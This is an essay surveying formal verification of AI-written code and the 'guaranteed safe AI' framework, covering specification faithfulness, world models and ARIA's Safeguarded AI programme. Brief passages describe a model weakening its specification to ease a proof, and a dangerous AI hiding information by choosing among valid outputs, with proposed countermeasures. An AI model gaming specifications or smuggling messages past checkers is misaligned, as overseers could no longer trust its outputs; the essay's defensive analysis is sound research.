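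The impossibility theorem is about definitions. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The statement is trivial if r exists. But if the equation is x + y = n, every n has the solution x = n, y = 0, so no n fits the definition and r is undefined. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must decline to translate such a passage.

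A careless translator could use a Lean function that finds the smallest member of a set of natural numbers and returns 0 if the set is empty. Then r is 1, the remark becomes 2² = 1 + 2 + 1, and Lean accepts it.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for equations with nine or more unknowns, no program can always determine whether such an n exists. This holds even if the program can use an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program will stop. Roughly, the program could use the oracle to check any single n, because a search for a solution either stops or runs forever. But if no n qualifies, the program would have to check every natural number and would never finish.

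Definitions with more layers, such as "the smallest n such that for every a there is a b for which …", are harder still. Bastounis and colleagues measure this difficulty by counting *limits*. The halting problem needs one limit. We can run a program for longer and longer, guessing that it will never stop unless we have seen it stop. The guess is eventually right, although we may never know when it has become right. The textbook problem needs two limits, and each extra layer adds another. "Harder than any computational problem" therefore means harder than any problem solvable with some fixed number of limits.

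To meet the theorem's standard, a translator must always give an answer, either a faithful translation or a statement that none exists, and must be right for every passage in this infinite family. Human translators couldn't do that either. Like Rice's theorem, the result rules out a method that handles every case, but it has little bearing on the cases people usually encounter.

In practice, a translator can also reply that it isn't sure, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy one would often have to. It can put the doubt into the formal statement, as in "if n exists, then the equation for r holds", or ask the author whether the text is meant to claim that n exists. If it is, the proof must also show that n exists. If the author is wrong about that, or the proof is too hard to find, the checker rejects the output and nobody is misled.

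The trick with the empty set matters more in practice, because ordinary specifications can have the same problem. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so someone who specifies an average as the sum of a list divided by its length also requires the average of an empty list to be 0. They may not have noticed this, and may have wanted an error message instead.

Work on specifications usually has a more modest aim than the one in the theorem. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) looks for a faithful translation of a description of a program, not the single authoritative one, because natural language is ambiguous. Lahiri distinguishes autoformalisation from *intent formalisation*, which turns a user's informal wishes into checkable specifications. A request to a coding agent is incomplete, so there is no complete text to translate faithfully. The task is to settle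 the points most likely to cause a misunderstanding, and the user is available to answer questions.

### When one model writes both the specification and the proof

Translation also fails often in cases far from the theoretical limit. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) evaluated systems that translate mathematical statements into Lean. For graduate-level mathematics, one agent's statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the originals only 60.5% of the time.

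In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote reactions from Lean users. One user looked at a book for which Meta had reported 56% of the statements as formalised, and could not find a single statement without a fatal error. Other AI systems had carried out most of the project's checks for faithfulness.

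If the same model writes the specification, the program and the proof, it may misunderstand the request. All three will then be consistent with one another, but none will match what the user meant. The proof won't reveal the mistake, because it only shows that the program satisfies the mistaken specification.

The model may also weaken the specification to make the proof easier, so ATLAS freezes the specification before the model writes the program. The agents in *Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V* (2026), which write fast database code in Rust together with proofs, can also read but not edit the files that contain the specification. They produced verified code for all 28 types of query in the project, as well as a general-purpose database engine. Locking the specification prevents the agents from changing it, but doesn't show that it matches what people meant.

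Asking a second model to review the specification is only a partial safeguard. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of Verus specifications in which language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

A model can also describe the wrong program. The team behind the benchmark SysMoBench asked Claude for a formal description of how etcd, a database that runs on several servers, implements Raft, a published method for keeping servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description from the appendix of the original Raft paper. Claude's description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Leading models' descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real program. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the description and the program on the same random inputs and comparing the results. This catches some of these errors but doesn't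 prove the two equivalent.

### Testing a specification

Testers can evaluate a specification before the program is written, as ATLAS does with its palindrome examples. Lahiri's version needs only a few inputs with their correct outputs. The specification should accept each correct output and reject altered versions of it. Lahiri calls these properties soundness and completeness, but they describe the specification, not the checker.

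He applies the tests to a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, and it didn't allow repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". Lahiri's correction requires an element to be in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the two versions give these verdicts:

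| Result | Is it right? | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2, 3, 4 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | No | Accepts | Rejects |

GPT-4's version accepts two of the four wrong results, including the empty list, which careless specifications of sorting also accept. In the full evaluation, automated tests found three specifications that experts had miscategorized and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

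The value of such tests depends on the examples. If no example contains a repeated number, the tests can't show whether the specification handles repeats correctly. The altered outputs should also resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. Sometimes an altered output is another correct answer. Testers should check the precondition separately, because the vacuous specification that Nair and colleagues built got perfect scores while excluding every input that mattered.

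Another way to measure a specification is to see whether it catches real bugs. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. Some of the bugs they caught had escaped Daikon, an older tool that infers rules from a program's behaviour. This is better than having no specification, but programs verified against such postconditions could still have many bugs. The team that verified Signal's code ran a similar test by reintroducing two old bugs.

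An SMT solver can look for weaknesses without any examples. If S(i, o) means that the specification accepts output o for input i, people can ask the solver for values that satisfy

S(i, o₁) and S(i, o₂) and o₁ ≠ o₂.

For GPT-4's specification, the solver could return the two lists above with the outputs "2" and "empty list", which shows that the specification is missing something. For the corrected version, it could return "2, 3" and "3, 2", and the user would have to decide whether the order matters. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the specification allows at most one output for each input, but that output could still be wrong.

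People can also check a specification by trying to prove consequences that should follow from it. Suppose a bank specifies that a transfer lowers the sender's balance by the amount sent and raises the recipient's balance by the same amount. The bank's total deposits should then stay the same, but an attempt to prove this fails because the specification doesn't mention other customers. A program could empty their accounts during the transfer and still meet the specification. The bank needs to add that all other balances stay unchanged.

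It also doesn't follow from the specification that every permitted transfer has an acceptable result. If a customer transfers $10 from an account holding $100 to that same account, the new balance has to be both $90 and $110. The bank must either forbid such transfers or state what should happen.

The same approach works in mathematics. The smallest of the exceptional groups in the classification has 7,920 elements, so proving that the formal definition gives a group of this size is good evidence that the definition is right. But people only test the consequences they think of, so a requirement they forgot to specify, such as keeping data after a crash, is likely to go untested too.

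### Asking the user

None of these tests can determine what the user wanted. Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", so the aim is to learn as much as possible from each question put to the user.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, does this by generating several programs from the same request and looking for inputs that give different outputs. If the request is for the common elements of two lists, some programs will keep repeated numbers and others won't. TiCoder shows the user the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] and asks whether the result should be [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. The user never has to read a formula, and the answer also becomes a test for later versions of the program.

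In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The developers also found the work less demanding. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. Generating many versions of a large program takes a lot of computation. If all the versions reflect the same misunderstanding, they won't differ on that point, so TiCoder will have no difference to use as a question for the user.

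Another method is to translate the formal specification back into ordinary language. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett automate this for laws from two Texas codes. Their system formalises a rule, translates it back into English, formalises that translation, and uses a formal tool to check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they differ, the system tries to find and repair the step that went wrong.

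Agreement between the two formal versions is evidence of a good translation, but it can miss an error made in the first step. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a translator that turns "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into a statement about prime numbers. The translation back into English would then mention primes, and so would the second formal version, so the two formal versions would match. A person who compared the back-translation with the original English would notice the error immediately. That comparison is much easier than reading Lean, although it depends on the back-translation being accurate.

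### Has the difficulty only moved?

Critics object that AI has replaced one hard task with another. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, point out that seL4 took years of expert work on its specification before any proof mattered. They say that before people can verify even a queue that several parts of a program use at once, they have to decide such things as whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations another part of the program can interrupt. If those decisions are wrong, a proof based on them is still valid but isn't useful.

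Kleppmann agrees that the challenge moves to defining the specification. He considers this progress because writing a specification is "vastly easier and quicker" than writing the proof by hand. He also expects AI to help translate between formal and natural language, and calls the loss of subtleties in translation a "manageable risk". The results for autoformalisation suggest that the risk is manageable only if someone checks the translation.

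Kleppmann's comparison matters less now that people no longer write most proofs by hand. Someone deciding whether to trust a program written by AI can read the specification, read the code, or rely on tests, and reading the specification is sometimes much better. For example, the main theorem about the verified version of zlib is a single equation, and people don't have to review it again when the program changes.

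AI agents have used this freedom to make that program faster. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the agents repeatedly rewrote parts of it and kept a change only if the proof still worked. In one benchmark, the program compressed 212 megabytes of files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust version took 5.77 seconds, though other libraries were faster than both. The benchmark is also needed because the equation doesn't cover speed or the size of the compressed files.

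Established standards can also save work, because engineers have already debated what they should require. 3DGen, another system that Lahiri describes, uses AI agents to translate published descriptions of network formats into a specialised formal language, and existing software provides plenty of examples for testing the translation. A separate tool then generates a provably correct program for reading each format. The system has covered 20 formats.

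Other specifications save much less reading. The Signal project's trusted lines and the 5,600 lines behind Axiom's theorem take experts a long time to review, even though the proofs are far longer. An application with hundreds of special cases, such as one that calculates taxes, may need a specification about as long as its code. The specification can still be easier to understand, because it can leave out how to compute the result efficiently. But if reviewers skim it because the program comes with a proof, they may miss an error they would have caught in unverified code.

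## Specifications about the physical world and society

A specification that a hospital must not lose power involves cables, storms and repair crews. Unlike the lists in a specification for a sorting function, these don't appear in an AI system's output for a checker to inspect. Before anyone can prove that such a specification holds, people have to build a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect the hospital. The proof applies only to the hospital as the model describes it.

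*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known framework for such specifications. It argues that developers of the most dangerous AI systems should have to demonstrate safety, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do, and that tests alone can't provide enough evidence. The framework has three parts: a world model, a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*, which plays the checker's role and provides a quantitative guarantee relative to the world model.

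In the formal version, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what could happen next. Using a set lets people leave open what they don't know, such as the exact chance that a cable fails. The specification assigns a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability of avoiding harm, to each combination of a policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The verifier calculates or estimates this score, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

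### From a world model to a bound on harm

Suppose an AI system schedules maintenance on the two power lines to a hospital, either of which can supply it alone. The specification is that the chance of the hospital losing power during the next year is at most 1%. According to the world model:

- each line fails in any given hour with a probability of at most 0.1%;
- the lines fail independently of each other;
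- crews have a failed line working again by the start of the next hour.

A checker first confirms that the schedule never disconnects a line without a temporary replacement. The hospital then loses power only if both lines fail in the same hour, which has a probability of at most 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. A year has 8,760 hours, so the risk for the year is at most 0.88%, and the schedule meets the specification.

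This bound holds in the model. To allow for mistakes in the model, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that it is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each of n steps. A policy that provably meets its specification in the model then meets it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the model itself allows a probability δ of harm, we can add the two risks:

Pr[harm] ≤ δ + nε.

The bound for the hospital is 0.96% if ε is one in ten million. If ε is one in a million, the bound rises to 1.75% and the schedule no longer provably meets the specification.

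A model that assumes two power lines fail independently is wrong if a storm can bring down both at once. If such storms come once every ten years on average, the real risk of losing both lines is about 10% a year, however carefully people have checked a proof based on the model.

Estimating ε is the hardest part. By the rule of three, engineers would need 30 million hours of observation without a mistake to show that ε is below one in ten million. Observing a single pair of lines for that long would take more than 3,400 years. Engineers could combine records from many lines, but would then have to assume that the lines are alike. The bound on real-world harm is therefore at best a statistical guarantee, even though the step from the model to δ is proved.

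### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | "Verifier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | Standard set of tests |
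| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks for some human concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Search that also uses the system's internal states |
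| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Method that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Proven bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof that people can read |

They consider only levels 8 to 10 of the last column strong enough. In the hospital example, the calculation is at level 10, because a person can follow all of it. The specification is at level 3, and so is the world model if experts have audited it. A system can mix levels, for instance by describing its sensors more rigorously than its users. But a high level in one column doesn't make up for a low one in another. For example, a bound proven relative to a level 1 world model is proven only for a simulator that nobody understands.

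### Defining harm

"Nobody may come to harm" is much harder to specify than a simple requirement such as "the hospital must have power". Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that gives each outcome a utility from 0 to 1 and sets a *default* utility, which represents what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome whose utility is below the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

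Suppose a medical system recommends drug A and the patient ends up with a utility of 0.5, while drug B would have led to 0.8. The recommendation caused harm if the default is 0.6 but not if it is 0.4, even though drug B would have been much better. Somebody has to choose the default, and for a serious disease people may disagree about what is normal. The world model also has to predict what drug B would have done to this patient, which nobody can observe. Dalrymple and colleagues offer this definition of harm only as a starting point.

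Engineers often replace "harm" with something they can measure, such as blood pressure. This can work well until a powerful system searches for plans that satisfy the measure, because some of those plans may still hurt people. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not just practical. Part of the argument is a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. Like the similar result for neural networks, this proof does not rule out narrow specifications such as the hospital's.

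### Do proofs apply to the physical world?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool called PropCheck to show that bugs would not make the lander's software fail. They proved nothing about the physical landing, or even about a short circuit in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. By that estimate, about 40% of missions would still have failed if proofs had prevented every software failure.

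Nora Ammann, who helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and now directs ARIA's programme, replied to Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but says the model has to be sound, not exact. For example, "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody knows the temperature. The bounds on line failures in the hospital example work the same way.

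One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The simulation used three extra springs to represent the contact between the ball and the soft rubber, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But Ammann acknowledges that this approximation has no certified limit on its error, so the robot is evidence that simple models can be useful but not that they can support a guarantee.

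The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, makes the related objection that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. Ammann proposes to monitor the system and switch to a backup if observations contradict the model. A critic commented on her post that this would be "entirely pointless" if we really had a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the model being right, as the wet-road braking example showed, and monitoring tests whether it is.

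The evidence supports Dickson's case against promising certainty about the physical world. Dickson attributes this promise to most advocates of guaranteed safe AI, but the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also covers probability bounds and even some estimates. The engineering record supports Ammann's claim that imperfect models can make well-understood machines much safer. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory reduced this to less than 0.4%. Engineers achieved this with approximate models and without proving that any bridge would stand.

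### Models of bodies and societies

Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of an especially simple kind, with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.

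Ammann replies that showing a virus can't infect people doesn't require predicting the course of the illness. It would be enough to compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This test would be sound but not complete, because it would also reject some useful gene therapies. The property is narrower than "harmless", since a virus that destroyed wheat would pass. Ammann admits that the wider plan this test belongs to is too hard for current technology.

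Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, proposes a simpler solution in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and a synthesis machine would provably make nothing else. This needs no model of the human body, because the specification only describes what the machine may make. The board could still make mistakes, and somebody might join permitted pieces into a dangerous sequence.

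Omohundro says that he and the physicist Max Tegmark never proposed a system that decides automatically which sequences are safe. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes an AI agent that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit, so Dickson was criticising a real proposal. Judging by the simulation record, a detailed version of that proposal is far away, and Omohundro's list is much more realistic.

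The two sides largely agree about society. Dickson points out that people modeling misinformation can't know whether a chatbot's answer will end up in a private email or a political speech. Ammann doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could leave human behaviour unspecified, so that the proof must hold for everything people might do. This can work for pedestrians, because there is a limit to how fast they can run. It fails for persuasion because no message is provably safe if the model allows readers to react to it in any way.

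A dangerous AI system might also hide messages in outputs that look harmless. If 1,024 maintenance schedules all meet the specification, the system can convey 10 bits of information by choosing one of them. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The system can then only submit that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Most practical tasks have many acceptable solutions, so people would have to add rules that single one out. Proving that no other solution qualifies could also be much harder than finding a good one.

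### Measuring the starting point

Even a perfect model of the human body would need data about the particular person being modeled. Dickson cites a project in which Google researchers spent years mapping about one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann answers that only exact predictions need complete data, and that a range is often enough to prove that a limit holds.

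Who is right depends on whether small uncertainties grow. A pendulum released from rest never swings higher than where it started, so measuring its starting height to the nearest centimetre gives an equally precise limit on its height forever. But if the uncertainty about a temperature doubles every day, a range of 0.1 degrees grows to more than 100 degrees in ten days. That range still contains the true temperature, but it is so wide that it rules out no plausible temperature.

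Frequent measurements help. If engineers remeasure the temperature every morning, the range never exceeds 0.2 degrees. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, then verifying it again. Dickson expects guarantees to last only for short periods at best, while Ammann thinks even short ones could be very useful. She recommends the approach for well-understood fields where chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains. Her reply is convincing for those fields, but it doesn't answer Dickson's objection about brains.

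### Can AI build the models?

Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably help people find proofs, but expected no comparable help with models and specifications until superintelligence existed, when it would be too late. The proofs about Signal and the open-source libraries have confirmed the prediction about proofs.

Ammann expects AI assistants to draft world models and look for counterexamples while human experts write the final version. She cites WorldCoder, an early system that builds a model of its environment by writing code. So far there is much less evidence that AI can do this kind of modeling work than that it can write proofs. Neither she nor Omohundro cites an AI-written model of a human body or a national power grid with a proven limit on its error.

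### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, which has a budget of £59 million, is the largest practical test of these ideas described here. As Ammann recounts in the new version of its thesis, the programme originally aimed, in early 2024, to show that frontier AI can produce economic value in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs. The planned applications included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

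ARIA planned to award £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine learning that the gatekeepers would need, with applications due by 1 October 2025, but it later cancelled the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary progress would soon supply many of the skills ARIA had intended to pay for, and that he would probably have selected none of the applicants anyway.

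The programme moved the £18 million to tooling, meaning the languages and software for writing models, specifications and proofs. Researchers on its theory projects are looking for ways to describe systems that mix software, physics and chance. The list from Ammann's programme includes 22 of these projects. Other teams are building a database where many AI agents can store and check proofs at once, and interfaces that help people audit the agents' work.

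In a thesis published in May 2026, Ammann wrote that the programme changed direction because AI had progressed faster than expected and a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Dalrymple told ARIA that results come faster in information technology and that more people can now carry out sophisticated attacks. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall, which could protect power grids and water systems whose connections once used dedicated wires but now run over the internet. An earlier American programme, HACMS, had shown that this kind of protection can work when its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

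Teams in the new programme work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each system they verify. In December 2026, the web page of Ammann's programme invited further proposals but reported no results from applications.

ARIA's first reason supports Ammann against Dickson, because general-purpose models acquired useful skills sooner than the programme's designers had planned for. Its second reason is political. Neither reason is that an attempt to model a power grid failed. But by starting with software and leaving grids and medical devices for later, the programme has postponed the most important test of the 2024 framework. The 2026 thesis suggests that in fields such as climate science and epidemiology, checks may have to establish that a model is consistent rather than correct.

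### Early attempts outside software

The overview *Guaranteed-Safe AI* estimates that the field has the equivalent of 10 to 100 full-time staff. It notes that the approach requires solving "ontology", the problem of connecting a model's symbols with things in the world, but doesn't require uncovering an AI system's hidden knowledge.

Toxicity, which Atlas Computing has proposed as a subject for specifications, is hard to specify. Chemists could require that a new molecule not bind strongly to any protein on a list, and a program could check this against a model of how molecules bind. But a substance can cause harm in ways that aren't on the list. Methanol, for instance, does most of its damage after the liver turns it into formic acid. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends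 on facts about human cells that people have to measure.

SafePlanBench was an attempt to test the approach on AI agents. Manifund's *Seeking funding to develop and evaluate a new benchmark* describes how Agustín Martinez Suñé and Tan Zhi Xuan had a language model translate instructions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A conventional planning program then looked for a plan that followed all the safety rules. In the test problems, a robot moved between rooms and picked up and dropped objects.

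In preliminary experiments, the plans stayed safe even when the researchers attacked the system or severely distorted its inputs. But the guarantee covers only what the PDDL file describes. If the file doesn't mention that glass breaks, a valid plan may include dropping a glass. The translation can also be wrong.

Martinez Suñé closed the project in 2026 and continued the work with a grant from ARIA, so the findings about safe plans remain preliminary. According to Manifund, the research led to a method for producing certificates that a system trained by reinforcement learning satisfies a temporal logic specification.

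*Guardian Angels in the Wild* presents a benchmark of 200 higher-stakes scenarios, including driving and automatic insulin delivery. A language model writes a complete plan, and a simulator checks it before any of it is carried out. If the plan is unsafe, the model gets a limited number of attempts to repair it, or the system switches to a safe fallback.

The simulators are deterministic, so each check follows a single predicted course of events. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is 10 millimoles per litre and must not fall below 4. If the simulator assumes that each unit of insulin lowers it by 2, a dose of two units is safe because it leads to 6. But if each unit lowers it by 3.5 that day, the same dose leads to 3, which is too low. A dose could be proved safe for every effect between 2 and 3.5 only if it were at most 1.7 units. This limit would better protect the patient from low blood sugar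 but would leave their blood sugar high more often.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

A checker can confirm that the hospital's risk is at most 1% in the model, but it can't determine whether 1% is low enough. A third power line would reduce the risk, but it would cost money that the hospital could spend on nurses. Dalrymple and colleagues write that specifications should contain society's criteria for risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. They consider formal specifications more democratic than opaque training methods, because regulators and the public can read and challenge the assumptions.

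A written specification has an advantage over an unwritten standard, but most people can't read one in probabilistic temporal logic. Even a clear number for the acceptable risk doesn't show who bears it. If an AI system manages a region's power grid, the specification might allow one large blackout every ten years or many small ones, and it might protect cities better than villages. The people who benefit from cheaper electricity may also not be the ones who lose power.

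Ammann treats this as research for the social sciences as well as for mathematics. ARIA's programme includes research on ways for different groups to deliberate about acceptable risks, and on bargaining methods that combine their preferences even when some are uncertain. Such a method can make a decision more legitimate, but the choice of method is political. A majority could vote to accept a risk that falls almost entirely on a minority, and if every group had a veto, one group could block a project that would save many lives.

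### Can a regulator rely on somebody else's proof?

Suppose the company that makes the scheduling system gives a regulator its proof. The regulator can check the proof by machine without trusting the company, and its own engineers can judge whether the specification and world model are reasonable. The regulator still needs to know that the proof is about the system the hospital uses.

Dickson considers this a serious obstacle. A proof about a DNA synthesis machine doesn't show that the machine in front of us has the same circuits, or that nobody has added a backdoor. Users of an internet chatbot can't even see the machine it runs on. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require intensive and continuous inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept and could create new security risks.

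Ammann replies that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system. For software, the certificate can include a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The regulator calculates the hash of the installed program and compares it with the one in the certificate. If the program runs on somebody else's computer, a special chip can sign a statement about which program is running. Ammann agrees that the regulator must then trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

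A company that wants to keep its program secret could use a *zero-knowledge proof* to convince the regulator that the program meets a public specification without revealing anything else about it. This doesn't help if the world model is secret too, because the regulator would know that the risk is below 1% in some model but not whether that model includes storms.

Ammann's reply works well for software, but Dickson is right about machines, because a hash can't reveal a worn cable or a faulty sensor. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs will help countries reach agreements even when they don't trust one another, and point to nuclear treaties whose parties can verify each other's activities. But nuclear verification depends heavily on site visits by inspectors. A regulator that relies on the hospital's proof would likewise have to send someone to inspect the power lines.
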